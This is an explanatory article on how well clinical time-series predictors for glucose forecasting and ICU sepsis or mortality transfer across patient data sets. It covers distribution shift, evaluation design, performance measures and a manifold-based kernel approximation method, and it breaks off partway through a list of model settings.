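# Cross-Dataset Transfer of Clinical Time-Series Predictors

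## What does a clinical time-series predictor learn, and what differs between patient data sets?

A clinical time-series predictor is a model that uses a patient's recent measurements to forecast a later measurement or event. People with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies make little or no insulin, often wear a continuous glucose monitor (CGM), a sensor under the skin that typically gives a reading every 5 minutes. A predictor can use the last half hour of readings to estimate glucose half an hour ahead, early enough for the wearer to eat something or adjust an insulin dose. In an intensive care unit (ICU), predictors use vital signs and laboratory results to estimate the risk that a patient will die or develop a complication such as sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs.

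Researchers train a clinical time-series predictor on the records of one group of patients, called the source data set. In cross-dataset transfer, they apply it to a target data set, which contains the records of other patients from a different hospital, study or device. Sometimes the model does about as well on the target data set as a model trained on those patients would, and sometimes it does much worse.

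### From a patient record to training pairs

A continuous glucose monitor (CGM) record is a long series of glucose readings. To train a predictor on it, researchers turn it into pairs, each made of a short window of consecutive readings and a later reading to predict. The time between the last reading in the window and the later reading is the prediction horizon. *A function approximation approach to the prediction of blood glucose levels* (Mhaskar, Pereverzyev and van der Walt, 2021) uses windows of seven readings, which span 30 minutes, and horizons of 30, 60 or 90 minutes.

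Suppose a patient's readings from 8:00 to 8:30 are 142, 138, 133, 127, 122, 116 and 111 mg/dL, and the reading at 9:00 is 78. The seven numbers are the input and 78 is the outcome. The next pair drops the 142, takes in the reading from 8:35, and has the 9:05 reading as its outcome. If $s(t_j)$ is the glucose reading at step $j$, then for a 30-minute horizon

$$x_j = (s(t_{j-6}), \ldots, s(t_j)), \qquad y_j = s(t_{j+6}),$$

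and training is the search for a function $f$ such that $f(x_j)$ comes close to $y_j$, above all on windows that were not in the training data.

An unbroken record of $N$ readings yields $N - 12$ such pairs. In one of the data sets that Mhaskar and colleagues use, patients average about 222 readings (roughly eighteen and a half hours), or about 210 pairs each. Neighboring windows share six of their seven readings, so the number of patients is a better guide to the variety in the training data than the number of pairs. Mhaskar and colleagues use all of a patient's data for either training or testing, which keeps near-copies of the training windows out of the test.

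*MetaboNet-Bench* (Jeffries, Wolff and colleagues, 2026), a public benchmark for glucose forecasting, allows models 15 hours of past readings and lets some use insulin doses and carbohydrate intake as well. Its main horizon is 30 minutes, chosen because of its role in the control algorithms of automated insulin pumps. At horizons of up to 15 minutes, extending the recent slope in a straight line did about as well as several far more complex models, and occasionally better, but it fell behind at longer horizons. What a model has learned about its source patients in particular therefore presumably matters more the further ahead it forecasts.

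In glucose forecasting, the outcome is a number on the same scale as the input, and the sensor supplies it half an hour later. ICU models more often predict whether an event will occur. Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023), in *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, divide each ICU stay into hourly steps. At every hour, a neural network uses what staff have recorded so far on 52 variables to estimate the probability that sepsis or acute kidney injury will begin within the next 6 hours. In training, the outcome for an hour is 1 if onset follows within 6 hours and 0 otherwise. The hours just after onset also count as 1, which penalizes the model for missing an event that has just begun. They predict death in the ICU only once per stay, after the first 24 hours.

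A value forecast converts easily into an event forecast. Blood glucose of at most 70 mg/dL counts here as hypoglycemia, above 70 to 180 as euglycemia (the normal range), and above 180 as hyperglycemia, so a forecast of 65 is also a forecast of hypoglycemia. A forecast of hypoglycemia, however, does not give a specific glucose value. Events can also be hard to label. No instrument measures sepsis directly, for example, so Rockenschaub and colleagues label a patient as septic when a standard organ-failure score rises by at least two points and the record shows signs that clinicians suspected an infection. The model therefore learns to predict the output of this rule, which depends on what a hospital records.

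### The data manifold

Each seven-reading window is a point in seven-dimensional space, with one axis per reading. If CGM readings run from 40 to 400 mg/dL, every window lies in a seven-dimensional cube with sides of length 360. Real windows occupy only a small part of this cube because glucose changes slowly compared with a 5-minute step, so each reading is close to the one before it. No patient produces a window such as 60, 300, 80, 350, 70, 310, 90. Suppose, for illustration, that successive readings never differ by more than 15 mg/dL. Once the first reading is fixed, each later reading must fall in a band at most 30 mg/dL wide around the previous one, so the possible windows fill at most $(30/360)^6$ of the cube, or about one part in three million.

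The windows inside that sliver have more structure. If glucose always moved in a straight line over half an hour, two numbers (the latest level and the slope) would determine all seven readings, and every window would lie on a flat two-dimensional sheet. If the path could also bend, describing it would take a third number, and the windows would lie on a three-dimensional surface. Mathematicians call a smooth surface of any dimension a manifold. The data manifold is the lower-dimensional surface that the input windows are assumed to lie on or near. Sensor noise pushes real windows slightly off any smooth surface.

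The claim that windows of glucose readings gather around a smooth surface with a definite dimension is an assumption. Mhaskar, Pereverzyev and van der Walt observed in *A deep learning approach to diabetic blood glucose prediction* (2017) that the readings are not dense in a Euclidean cube. They turned to manifold methods for that reason, since classical approximation theory works with data that fill out a known region such as a cube or a sphere. The windows almost certainly leave most of the cube empty, but this doesn't establish that they gather around a smooth surface, and the 2021 paper says only that the unknown function "may be supported" on one.

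The manifold matters for transfer because training pairs provide information about outcomes only in the regions their windows cover, and the model extrapolates elsewhere. The two data sets in the 2021 paper, labeled D and J, both come from children with type 1 diabetes but cover the space quite differently. Mean glucose is 128 mg/dL in D and 164 in J. Hypoglycemic readings make up 13.5% of the average patient's record in D and 4.3% in J, while hyperglycemic readings make up 16.7% in D and 37.7% in J. Training on D therefore provides comparatively few examples of the high-glucose windows that are common in J. These averages cannot establish whether the two sets lie on different manifolds or on different parts of the same one.

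Mhaskar and colleagues hold that their 2021 method needs no information about the data manifold except its dimension, so one could "in principle" train it on one data set and apply it to another that lies on a different manifold. This argument concerns the inputs. It leaves open whether the same input window leads to the same later glucose in both groups of patients, and answering that requires looking at inputs and outcomes together.

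### Three kinds of distribution shift

Write $p(x)$ for how often each input occurs in a data set, $p(y)$ for how often each outcome occurs, and $p(y \mid x)$ for how the outcomes are spread among patients with the same input $x$. The joint distribution $p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$ covers all three. Distribution shift is any difference between source and target in this joint distribution:

$$p_{\text{source}}(x, y) \neq p_{\text{target}}(x, y).$$

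Fernández-Narro (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, separates three forms of it, according to which distribution changes.

Covariate shift is a change in $p(x)$, such as a different mix of patients. In the data of Rockenschaub and colleagues, surgical patients account for 72% of the ICU stays in a Dutch data set, AmsterdamUMCdb, and 19% in an American one, eICU. If the same measurements carry the same risk in both, what a model learned from AmsterdamUMCdb still holds in eICU, but it may have learned little about the non-surgical patients who account for most eICU stays.

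Label shift, which Fernández-Narro calls prior probability shift, is a change in $p(y)$. Acute kidney injury occurred in 18.6% of eligible stays in AmsterdamUMCdb and 41.7% of those in MIMIC-IV, which comes from a hospital in Boston. In the textbook case, patients who develop the condition look the same in both places but are more common in one. Even then, the correct risk for an individual changes. If a finding is twice as common in patients who go on to kidney injury as in those who do not, Bayes' theorem gives a patient with that finding a risk of about 31% at the Amsterdam rate and about 59% at the Boston rate. The gap between these two data sets is probably not a textbook case, since Rockenschaub and colleagues caution that such differences may reflect the patients, the quality of the records, or both.

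Concept shift is a change in $p(y \mid x)$, meaning that the same input goes with a different outcome. For example, the sepsis rule used by Rockenschaub and colleagues counts an infection as suspected when a patient received antibiotics and staff also took a culture (a sample to grow bacteria from). But two of their four data sets, eICU and the Swiss HiRID, hold little or no information on cultures, so in those, antibiotics alone count as a suspected infection. A patient with antibiotics, no culture and failing organs is therefore labelled as having sepsis in HiRID but not in MIMIC-IV, even if every measurement is identical.

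Data can shift within a single hospital over time. For each year of MIMIC-IV from 2008 to 2019, Fernández-Narro trained a separate set of models to predict death in hospital, then tested them on every other year. During that period, American hospitals switched from the ninth edition of the International Classification of Diseases to the tenth, which raised the number of codes from about 13,000 to about 68,000. The years fell into two clusters, before and after the switch, and the drop in performance coincided with it, even though the study had first merged the codes of both editions into a few dozen broad chapters.

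In practice the three forms of shift occur together. This is unavoidable in glucose forecasting because the outcome is a later reading from the same series as the input. If patients in the target data set have higher glucose, both $p(x)$ and $p(y)$ change. Concept shift can arise from information the input window omits. Two people with the same seven readings are likely to have different later readings if one of them has just taken insulin, so a data set in which people dose insulin differently can have a different $p(y \mid x)$ even though the physiology is the same.

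### The data sets that recur

Few patient data sets are open to outside researchers, and the same ones turn up in study after study. For glucose there are two main sources:

- OhioT1DM, from the United States, covers 12 adults with type 1 diabetes for eight weeks each, with a CGM reading every 5 minutes. Marling and Bunescu (2020), in *The OhioT1DM Dataset for Blood Glucose Level Prediction*, describe its release in two halves, in 2018 and 2020. All 12 wore insulin pumps and the same model of sensor.
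- The DirecNet sets D and J come from American studies of CGM devices in children during the 2000s. Mhaskar and colleagues use the 25 patients with the most readings from each, for a total of 5,542 readings in D and 5,837 in J, again at 5-minute steps.

OhioT1DM has half as many people as D but about thirty times as many readings. A model trained on OhioT1DM is therefore trained on many readings from each of a few adults, while one trained on D has less than a day of data from each of 25 children.

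Intensive care has larger collections:

- MIMIC-III holds the records of 38,597 adult patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston from 2001 to 2012, according to *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*.
- MIMIC-IV, its successor, comes from the same hospital and runs from 2008 to 2019. Rockenschaub and colleagues count 75,652 ICU stays in it.
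- eICU covers 200,859 stays at 208 hospitals across the United States in 2014 and 2015, as *Cross-Silo Federated Learning for Predicting Successful Mechanical Ventilation Weaning* reports.
- HiRID comes from Bern University Hospital in Switzerland and has 33,905 admissions from 2008 to 2016. The count is from *A guide to sharing open healthcare data*.
- AmsterdamUMCdb, from the Netherlands, has 23,106 admissions of 20,109 patients from 2003 to 2016, by the same guide's count.

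The two MIMIC data sets come from the same hospital and share about five years of admissions, so transferring a model between them is a much easier test than transferring it from a hospital in Boston to one in Bern.

Sampling also varies. HiRID stores data every 2 minutes, while MIMIC-III records vital signs hourly, according to *Chinese experts' consensus on the application of intensive care big data*. Laboratory values are sparser still, because a result exists only if somebody ordered the test. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* describes routine clinical data as "often sporadic and noisy, reflecting the processes by which it was generated". Researchers have to convert two of these data sets to one format before any model can run on both. Rockenschaub and colleagues sort everything into hourly bins, fill gaps with the patient's last recorded value, and add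 a marker to distinguish filled-in values from measured ones.

Glucose data need similar treatment. *MetaboNet* (2026) merges public type 1 diabetes data sets into one resource of 3,135 people. Jeffries and colleagues built their benchmark on its public portion and had to interpolate readings from sensors that report less often than every 5 minutes. They also dropped data sets without usable carbohydrate records and everyone who injects insulin instead of using a pump. This kind of cleaning removes some of the difference between the source and target data sets, but it also excludes some patients.

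Differences between data sets would matter less if each hospital trained its own model on its own patients. Rockenschaub and colleagues observe that most ICU models are trained on data from a single hospital. Using such a model elsewhere assumes that the new hospital's patients resemble the old one's. If they don't, every new site has to retrain and retest the model, which a small hospital with few cases of sepsis a year may be unable to do. In glucose prediction, the same problem arises with individual patients. Much of the earlier work fitted a separate model to each patient, often on about the first 30% of that patient's readings, but someone who put on a sensor this morning has no such history, and their glucose can drop too low tonight.

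## How is transfer measured against same-dataset performance?

To measure how much performance is lost by using a predictor trained on other people, researchers need to test it and a locally trained one on the same target patients.

### The train-and-test matrix

The results go in a train-and-test matrix, a table with a row for each training set and a column for each test set. The diagonal cells hold same-dataset performance, which is a model's score on held-out patients from the data set it was trained on. The other cells hold cross-dataset performance. The invented figures below give the root-mean-square error (RMSE, roughly the typical size of a forecast error) of 30-minute glucose forecasts in mg/dL.

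| Training set | Test on A | Test on B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 25 |
| B | 21 | 24 |
| None (repeat the last reading) | 23 | 34 |

The model trained on A has an error of 18 mg/dL on A and 25 mg/dL on B. That is only 1 mg/dL worse than the model trained on B, which has an error of 24 mg/dL there. Most of the 7 mg/dL rise therefore occurs because B is harder to predict, perhaps because its patients' glucose swings more. The model trained on B has a lower error on A, 21 mg/dL, than on B, but it is still 3 mg/dL worse on A than the model trained there.

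Write $E(A \to B)$ for the error of a model trained on A and tested on B. The change from the source's own score then splits into two parts:

$$E(A \to B) - E(A \to A) = [E(B \to B) - E(A \to A)] + [E(A \to B) - E(B \to B)].$$

With the invented figures, this is 7 = 6 + 1 from A to B, and −3 = −6 + 3 from B to A. The first bracket is the difference in difficulty between the two data sets, as estimated from locally trained models. The second is the transfer gap, which is the performance of a model trained on the target minus that of a model trained on the source, both measured on the same target test patients. For an error measure, the subtraction is reversed, so a positive gap always means that the model trained on the source is worse.

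Studies often report only how much a model's score changes between the dataset it was trained on and the new one. Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026) applied a sepsis model trained on MIMIC-IV to BerlinICU, a dataset from the Charité hospital in Berlin, in *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*. The model's AUROC (the probability that it ranks a random case with the event above a random case without it) was 0.84 on MIMIC-IV and 0.67 on BerlinICU. They report no model trained on the Berlin patients, so it is unclear how much of the 0.17 drop such a model would have recovered.

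### Why two baselines

The retrained model shows what local data could achieve. The persistence baseline, which repeats the last reading, shows how accurate a forecast can be without any training. In the invented table, local training on B reduces the error from 34 to 24, and the model transferred from A achieves 9 points of that 10-point reduction. On A, local training reduces the error by 5 points, but the transferred model reduces it by only 2.

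A transfer gap can also be small because the local model is bad. A model trained on 25 children with less than a day of data each may be weak, and a transferred model could match it without being very useful. Comparing both models with persistence would reveal this, since persistence needs no training data.

In *ICare-DT*, Li, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on 140,473 intensive care stays from eICU to forecast whether a vital sign, such as heart rate, would cross its training-set average in the next 6, 12 or 24 hours. Their main question was whether forecasts improve as the model receives more of a patient's record, so they compared each up-to-date forecast with one the same model had made for the same period at hour 6 of the stay. On eICU test patients, the up-to-date forecast was better in all 12 combinations of vital sign and forecast period. When they applied the model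 to MIMIC-IV without further training, the up-to-date forecast was significantly better in 8 of 9 combinations, which met their preset criterion for success.

They also ranked patients by the last measured value of the vital sign, since a heart rate already close to the threshold is more likely to cross it. The model beat this ranking in 11 of 12 combinations on eICU but in only 1 of 9 on MIMIC-IV, where it was significantly worse in 2. For blood oxygen over the next 6 hours, the last value had an AUROC of 0.675 and the model about 0.59. So the benefit of fresh measurements transferred, but most of the model's advantage over the last value did not. The test included no version of the model trained on MIMIC-IV, so the last value may simply be hard to beat on that dataset.

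### Splitting and counting by patient

Neighboring glucose windows overlap, so splitting them at random would put near-copies of the training windows in the test set. Hospital stays raise a similar problem because some patients return. The MIMIC-IV records that Li and colleagues use contain 94,458 stays from 65,366 patients. *Learning Patient Representations from Partial Observations through Reconstruction and Latent Prediction* (2026) avoids this problem by keeping all of a patient's stays in the same split. It assigns 70% of patients to training, 15% to validation (for choosing the model's settings) and 15% to the final test. It uses only the training stays to compute the constants that put measurements on a common scale.

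Patient overlap between the target dataset's training and test sets makes the transfer gap look larger than it is. The overlap raises the diagonal score, from the model retrained on the target, but leaves the off-diagonal score, from the model trained elsewhere, unchanged. Other leaks, such as smoothing a glucose series with readings taken after the moment of the forecast, can inflate every score in the matrix.

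Ten thousand windows from 25 patients contain much less independent information than ten thousand windows from ten thousand patients, so an error bar that treats windows as independent will be too narrow. A common remedy is the patient bootstrap, which draws patients at random with replacement, includes all the data from each patient drawn, and recomputes the score. This is repeated perhaps 1,000 times, and the middle 95% of the scores gives the 95% confidence interval. For a transfer gap, each draw should score both models on the same patients, so that the effect of drawing difficult patients partly cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

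Variation between training runs doesn't measure the uncertainty that comes from testing on a limited sample of patients. Li and colleagues trained their network five times from different random starting points. For heart-rate crossings within 6 hours on eICU, the 95% interval across the five runs was 0.813 to 0.826. Resampling patients for one of the runs gave an interval of 0.784 to 0.860, almost six times as wide. Repeated random splits have a similar limitation. Mhaskar and colleagues average over 100 splits of each glucose data set, but every split draws on the same 25 children.

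To support claims about performance at new hospitals, researchers need to resample hospitals. The Berlin result has a narrow 95% interval of 0.66 to 0.68 because the data set has 40,132 stays. Those stays come from eight ICUs at two sites of one university hospital, the Charité, so the interval applies to other patients there and gives almost no information about performance at a different hospital. With a dataset such as eICU, which covers 208 hospitals, researchers can estimate how much performance varies between hospitals.

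### Performance measures and prevalence

RMSE squares each forecast error, averages the squares and takes the root:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(f(x_j) - y_j\bigr)^2}.$$

RMSE squares errors, which gives large ones extra weight. One miss of 20 mg/dL among four forecasts, with the other three perfect, counts as much as four misses of 10. RMSE also depends on how common each glucose range is. Suppose a model has an RMSE of 40 when glucose is low and 15 otherwise. Its overall RMSE would be 20.3 if 13.5% of readings were low, as in the DirecNet set D, but 16.9 if 4.3% were low, as in set J, even though it forecasts hypoglycemia equally badly in both.

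AUROC doesn't change with prevalence (how common the event is) as long as patients with the event look the same in both data sets and so do patients without it. Do and colleagues chose it as their main measure for this reason. But AUROC does change with the kind of patient in each group. They point out that septic ICU patients are easier to tell from a general hospital population than from other critically ill patients.

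AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, averages precision over all levels of recall. Recall is the share of events that the model catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. Precision depends directly on prevalence, so AUPRC does too. Sepsis occurred in 5.6% of the MIMIC-IV stays that Do and colleagues used and in 10.3% of the Berlin stays. If a model caught 80% of septic patients and raised a false alarm for 20% of the others, 19% of its alarms would be correct at the MIMIC-IV rate and 31% at the Berlin rate, even though its ability to tell patients apart would be the same. A model that ranks patients at random has an AUPRC about equal to the prevalence.

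AUPRC and AUROC can therefore move in opposite directions. In the eICU tests of Li and colleagues, 6.6% of eligible patients crossed the heart-rate threshold within 6 hours and 44.4% within 48 hours. Between those horizons, AUROC fell from 0.820 to 0.709 while AUPRC rose from 0.253 to 0.655. To make scores comparable, Do and colleagues removed some patients without sepsis until the share of septic patients was the same in every evaluation, and also reported AUPRC divided by prevalence. Within one column of the matrix, the borrowed and retrained models are tested on the same patients, so their scores can be compared directly without these adjustments. This is another reason to prefer the transfer gap to the drop from the model's score on its source dataset.

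Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed event rates. If 100 patients each have a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 of them should have the event. AUROC does not measure calibration because it depends only on how patients are ranked, and halving every predicted risk leaves the ranking unchanged. Li and colleagues' forecast of death within 48 hours had a respectable AUROC of 0.798 on eICU, but its average predicted risk was 0.23%, while 2.6% of the patients died. They attribute part of the shortfall to how they constructed the forecast. When an event is more common in the target dataset than in the source and patients are otherwise similar, a model trained on the source will predict risks that are too low, even if its AUROC is unchanged.

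To describe the mismatch between predicted and observed risk, researchers fit a logistic regression of the outcome on the log-odds of the predicted risk. Perfect calibration gives an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 or 0), is harder to interpret because it mixes calibration with ranking and depends on prevalence. Do and colleagues call their model reasonably calibrated in Berlin based on Brier scores between 0.04 and 0.09, but giving every patient the same 10.3% risk would score about 0.09 per patient. They also fitted a correction to four fifths of the Berlin data before assessing calibration on the remaining fifth, so their result is weak evidence that calibration transfers without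 local data.

### PRED-EGA

Prediction error-grid analysis (PRED-EGA) grades glucose forecasts by their likely clinical consequences. An error of 20 mg/dL matters little when glucose is 250 mg/dL, but at 65 mg/dL it can hide a hypoglycemic episode. The older Clarke error grid (1987) compares only the forecast and actual glucose levels, while PRED-EGA also compares how fast and in which direction they are changing.

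Mhaskar and colleagues apply it as follows:

1. Pair each forecast $f(x_j)$ with the reading $y_j$ that the sensor later gave.
2. Estimate the forecast's rate of change from the forecasts just before and just after it, and the actual rate from the corresponding readings. With values 5 minutes apart, both rates follow one formula, in which $u$ stands first for the forecasts and then for the readings:

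$$\text{rate}_j = \frac{u_{j+1} - u_{j-1}}{2 \times 10\ \text{minutes}}.$$

3. Sort the pairs by actual glucose into hypoglycemia, euglycemia and hyperglycemia, since the same error has different consequences in each.
4. Grade each forecast from the two comparisons as accurate, benign (wrong, but without serious consequences) or erroneous (wrong and potentially dangerous).
5. Report the percentage of each grade separately for the three ranges.

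The usual slope estimate divides by the 10 minutes between the two outer values, so the extra 2 in this formula halves both rates. This doesn't change their directions, but it would matter for any grade boundary set in mg/dL per minute.

Suppose three successive forecasts over 10 minutes are 80, 85 and 90 mg/dL, and the actual readings are 88, 80 and 72. RMSE would record a small error for the middle forecast, which is only 5 mg/dL off. PRED-EGA would also count the wrong direction, since the forecasts rise by 1 mg/dL per minute while glucose falls by 1.6. A wearer who trusts the forecast may skip a snack they need. PRED-EGA also penalizes jumpy forecasts, even when each is close to the truth.

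Separate percentages for each range make the results less sensitive to how common low and high readings are, much as AUROC is less sensitive to prevalence. The percentages have to be read together, because a model that always forecast 60 mg/dL would get many low readings about right but would be useless. An overall average can hide a failure in one range. In Mhaskar and colleagues' tests, a standard neural network was accurate for 83% of normal readings in set D but only 0.24% of low ones.

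### One sepsis model, six ways to score it

Even with the model, the patients and the measure fixed, researchers still have to decide which predictions to score. A sepsis model produces a new risk estimate every hour. Do and colleagues compared three common choices:

- Continuous evaluation scores every hourly prediction, and counts an hour as positive if sepsis begins within the next 6 hours.
- Fixed-horizon evaluation scores one prediction per patient, made 6 hours before onset.
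- Peak-score evaluation takes the highest risk the model gave each patient at any time before onset.

Patients who never develop sepsis have no onset, so researchers must also choose where these patients' records end. One option is to end them at discharge or day 7, whichever comes first. The other is onset matching, which gives each of these patients a pretend onset at the same number of hours after admission as the onset of a randomly chosen septic patient. Using each of the three strategies with and without matching produces six scores.

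Without matching, the Berlin AUROC was 0.67 under continuous evaluation, about the same for peak scores, and 0.61 at the fixed horizon. Plain logistic regression beat the neural network at the fixed horizon. On MIMIC-IV, AUROC was highest at the fixed horizon, slightly lower under continuous evaluation, and lowest for peak scores.

Matching lowered the MIMIC-IV score by 0.06 under continuous evaluation and by 0.14 at the fixed horizon, but barely changed the Berlin scores. Do and colleagues attribute this to unmatched records including the hours before discharge, when patients without sepsis are usually stable and easy to recognize. Matching raised peak scores by 0.04 on MIMIC-IV and 0.08 in Berlin, because longer, unmatched records give patients without sepsis more chances to reach a high risk score by luck.

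How much performance the model appears to lose in Berlin therefore depends on the scoring. Under continuous evaluation the drop is 0.17 without matching and 0.11 with it, so about a third of it comes from the choice of where to end the records of patients who never had sepsis. Do and colleagues prefer continuous evaluation without matching, since a real system would monitor patients until they leave. That seems right for judging how useful a model is in practice, but it makes the drop a poor measure of transfer unless a locally trained model is scored the same way.

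They also converted the scores into alarms. With the threshold set to catch 80% of sepsis onsets, patients without sepsis set off 0.25 alarms an hour in MIMIC-IV and 0.55 in Berlin. Silencing the system for 4 hours after each alarm reduced the rates to 0.06 and 0.14.

### Shared patients and reused test sets

Some patients appear in both MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV because the two data sets share a hospital and several years of admissions, so a matrix that includes both may not test transfer between independent groups of patients. To remove the overlap, Li and colleagues kept only the MIMIC-III patients whose records came from CareVue, the hospital's older record system, and who do not appear in MIMIC-IV. This reduced their count from 46,476 patients (including newborns) to 23,692. Without such a filter, a model trained on MIMIC-III may be tested on some of the same patients in MIMIC-IV, which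 raises the off-diagonal score and makes the transfer gap look smaller than it is. Patient leakage within the target data set makes the gap look larger.

Pairing MIMIC-III with MIMIC-IV remains common. *Actionwave* (2026), a benchmark for predictions from bedside waveforms, uses MIMIC-IV as a target for models trained on MIMIC-III. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, test their method on both data sets and split each by patient. Because the splits are made separately, the same patient can appear in the training part of one data set and the test part of the other. This does no harm when each model is trained and tested on the same data set, but agreement between the two data sets is weaker confirmation than agreement between two hospitals would be. Even if every shared patient were removed, the test would still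 cover only one hospital.

A test set can also lose its independence through repeated use. Each time researchers score a model on it and then change something, they learn a little about those patients, even if the model never trains on them. Li and colleagues kept a register of such uses and disclose 21 earlier rounds of analysis on their MIMIC-III test patients and 27 on their MIMIC-IV test patients, including tests of earlier versions of the same eICU-trained model.

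If 21 equally good models had test AUROCs that varied independently around the same true value with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best score would be about 0.019 too high on average. The real bias is probably smaller, because successive versions of one model tested on the same patients are far from independent. Li and colleagues fixed the analysis and the success criterion for the final MIMIC-IV test in advance, but they already knew the earlier results, and they treat all their findings as development evidence. This kind of selection tends to make a model look better than it is, so it could have inflated the 8 wins out of 9 over the hour-6 forecasts, but it is unlikely to explain the model's poor performance against the last measured value.

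## How can a predictor be built knowing only the dimension of the data manifold?

A glucose predictor has to estimate a function whose inputs lie on or near an unmapped surface. The usual approach is to map the surface first and then fit the function. *A direct approach for function approximation on data defined manifolds* (Mhaskar, 2019) gives a formula that skips the mapping. Mhaskar and colleagues then used this formula for the glucose predictor that, they argue, could in principle move to data from a different manifold. The formula removes a real obstacle to forecasting for new patients, but its mathematical guarantee is far too narrow to support that argument.

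### Mapping the manifold first

A smooth function on a circle can be approximated by a sum of a few low-frequency sine and cosine waves. The corresponding waves on other smooth closed surfaces are the eigenfunctions of the Laplace-Beltrami operator (a version of the second derivative for curved surfaces). If researchers knew these waves for the manifold of glucose windows, they could write a forecast as a weighted sum of the low-frequency ones.

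Since they don't know the manifold, they estimate the waves from the data:

1. Link every pair of windows with a weight such as $\exp(-|x_i - x_j|^2/t)$, which is close to 1 for similar windows and close to 0 for very different ones.
2. Arrange the weights in a matrix called the graph Laplacian.
3. Compute the matrix's eigenvectors. Each is a list with one number per window, and it approximates the height of one wave at each of those windows.
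4. Fit the known outcomes with a weighted sum of the first few eigenvectors, then read off the forecasts for the windows whose outcomes are unknown.

The estimates converge to the true waves as the number of windows grows. But an eigenvector has entries only for the windows in the graph, so the method can't make forecasts for a patient who arrives later. Test windows have to be in the graph from the start, even though their outcomes are missing. The 2017 glucose predictor of Mhaskar, Pereverzyev and van der Walt worked this way, and Mhaskar and colleagues give the need to include test windows as a main reason for replacing it. This restriction is a particular problem for cross-dataset transfer, because adding the target patients changes the graph and therefore the model.

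A workaround called the Nyström extension estimates each wave's height at a new point from its heights at the old ones. Mhaskar and O'Dowd (2024) object in *Learning on manifolds without manifold learning* that it has no guarantee of accuracy away from the manifold. Mhaskar, Tsoukanis and Jagtap (2026) point out in *An Approximation Theory Perspective on Machine Learning* that errors in the estimated waves also carry over into the forecasts. Other researchers estimate an atlas, a collection of local coordinate maps of the surface, but this also takes two stages, and both introduce errors.

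### Why a plain average falls short

The obvious way to avoid the mapping is to forecast by averaging the outcomes of similar windows, with Gaussian weights so that closer windows count more. This works for any new window, but it can be inaccurate. For example, at the lowest point of a valley in the function, the values on both sides are higher, so an average with positive weights comes out too high.

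Narrowing the Gaussian reduces this error, but a theorem of Belkin and Niyogi implies that the error is roughly proportional to $t$, the squared width, however smooth the function is. Mhaskar calls this saturation and attributes it partly to the positive weights and partly to the curvature of the manifold. The remedy is a kernel (weighting function) that is negative at some distances, so that errors from near and far neighbors can cancel.

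### Building the kernel

The construction starts from the Hermite polynomials, which follow a simple recursion:

$$h_0(x) = \pi^{-1/4}, \qquad h_1(x) = \sqrt{2}\,\pi^{-1/4}x, \qquad h_k(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{k}}\,x\,h_{k-1}(x) - \sqrt{\tfrac{k-1}{k}}\,h_{k-2}(x).$$

Multiplying each by a bell curve gives the Hermite functions, $\psi_k(x) = h_k(x)e^{-x^2/2}$. They are orthonormal, which means that the integral of $\psi_j\psi_k$ over the whole line is 1 if $j = k$ and 0 otherwise. A well-behaved function $g$ on the line is therefore a sum of Hermite functions with coefficients $\int g(y)\psi_k(y)\,dy$. Substituting these coefficients into the sum gives

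$$g(x) = \int g(y)\Bigl[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\psi_k(x)\psi_k(y)\Bigr]dy.$$

The sum in brackets acts as an ideal kernel, since integrating $g$ against it returns exactly $g(x)$. In practice the sum has to be finite, but cutting it off abruptly would leave ripples far from $x$. Mhaskar therefore fades the terms out with a smooth cutoff function $H$, which equals 1 up to 1/2, then falls to 0 at 1 and stays there.

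Now put the point where a forecast is wanted at the origin. The odd Hermite functions are all zero there, which leaves a kernel that depends only on the distance $r$ from that point:

$$\Phi_{n,1}(r) = \sum_{k=0,2,4,\ldots} H\bigl(\sqrt{k}/n\bigr)\,\psi_k(0)\,\psi_k(r).$$

This is the kernel for a one-dimensional manifold. On a flat space of $q$ dimensions, the same argument uses products of Hermite functions, one for each coordinate. The sum of all products of the same total degree doesn't change when the space is rotated, so once one point is at the origin, it again depends only on distance. For $q \geq 2$, the kernel $\Phi_{n,q}$ has the same form as $\Phi_{n,1}$, with $\psi_k(0)\psi_k(r)$ replaced by

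$$\sum_{j=0,2,\ldots,k} c_{(k-j)/2}\,\psi_j(0)\,\psi_j(r), \qquad c_0 = \pi^{-(q-1)/2}, \qquad c_s = \frac{q+2s-3}{2s}\,c_{s-1}.$$

The constants $c_s$ account for the other $q-1$ coordinates, which are all zero once the space is rotated to put the second point on the first axis.

Given $M$ training windows $x_j$ with outcomes $y_j$, the forecast for a window $x$ is

$$\hat F_{n,\alpha}(x) = \frac{n^{q(1-\alpha)}}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} y_j\,\Phi_{n,q}\bigl(n^{1-\alpha}|x - x_j|\bigr),$$

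which for $\alpha = 1$ is simply $\frac{1}{M}\sum_j y_j\,\Phi_{n,q}(|x-x_j|)$.

The formula uses straight-line distances between windows, even though the windows lie on a curved surface. This works because a smooth surface is nearly flat over short distances. For two points a short distance $\rho$ apart along the surface, the straight-line distance differs from $\rho$ by at most a constant times $\rho^3$. The kernel gives almost no weight to distant windows, so the sum behaves nearly as it would on a flat $q$-dimensional space, regardless of how that space is oriented within the seven dimensions of the windows.

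### What there is to choose

The formula uses the outcomes directly as coefficients, so nothing in it is optimized. Forecasting for a new patient requires computing only distances, kernel values and one weighted sum. A neural network, by contrast, starts with arbitrary weights and adjusts them to reduce its error on the training data, and it may stop at a poor solution.

Somebody still has to choose three settings:

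- The dimension $q$ determines the kernel's shape and height. The number of readings in a window affects the formula only through the distances.
- The degree $n$ controls how local the forecast is. The kernel's height grows like $n^q$, and for $\alpha = 1$ its width shrinks like $1/n$. A larger $n$ captures finer detail but leaves fewer windows to average out the noise.
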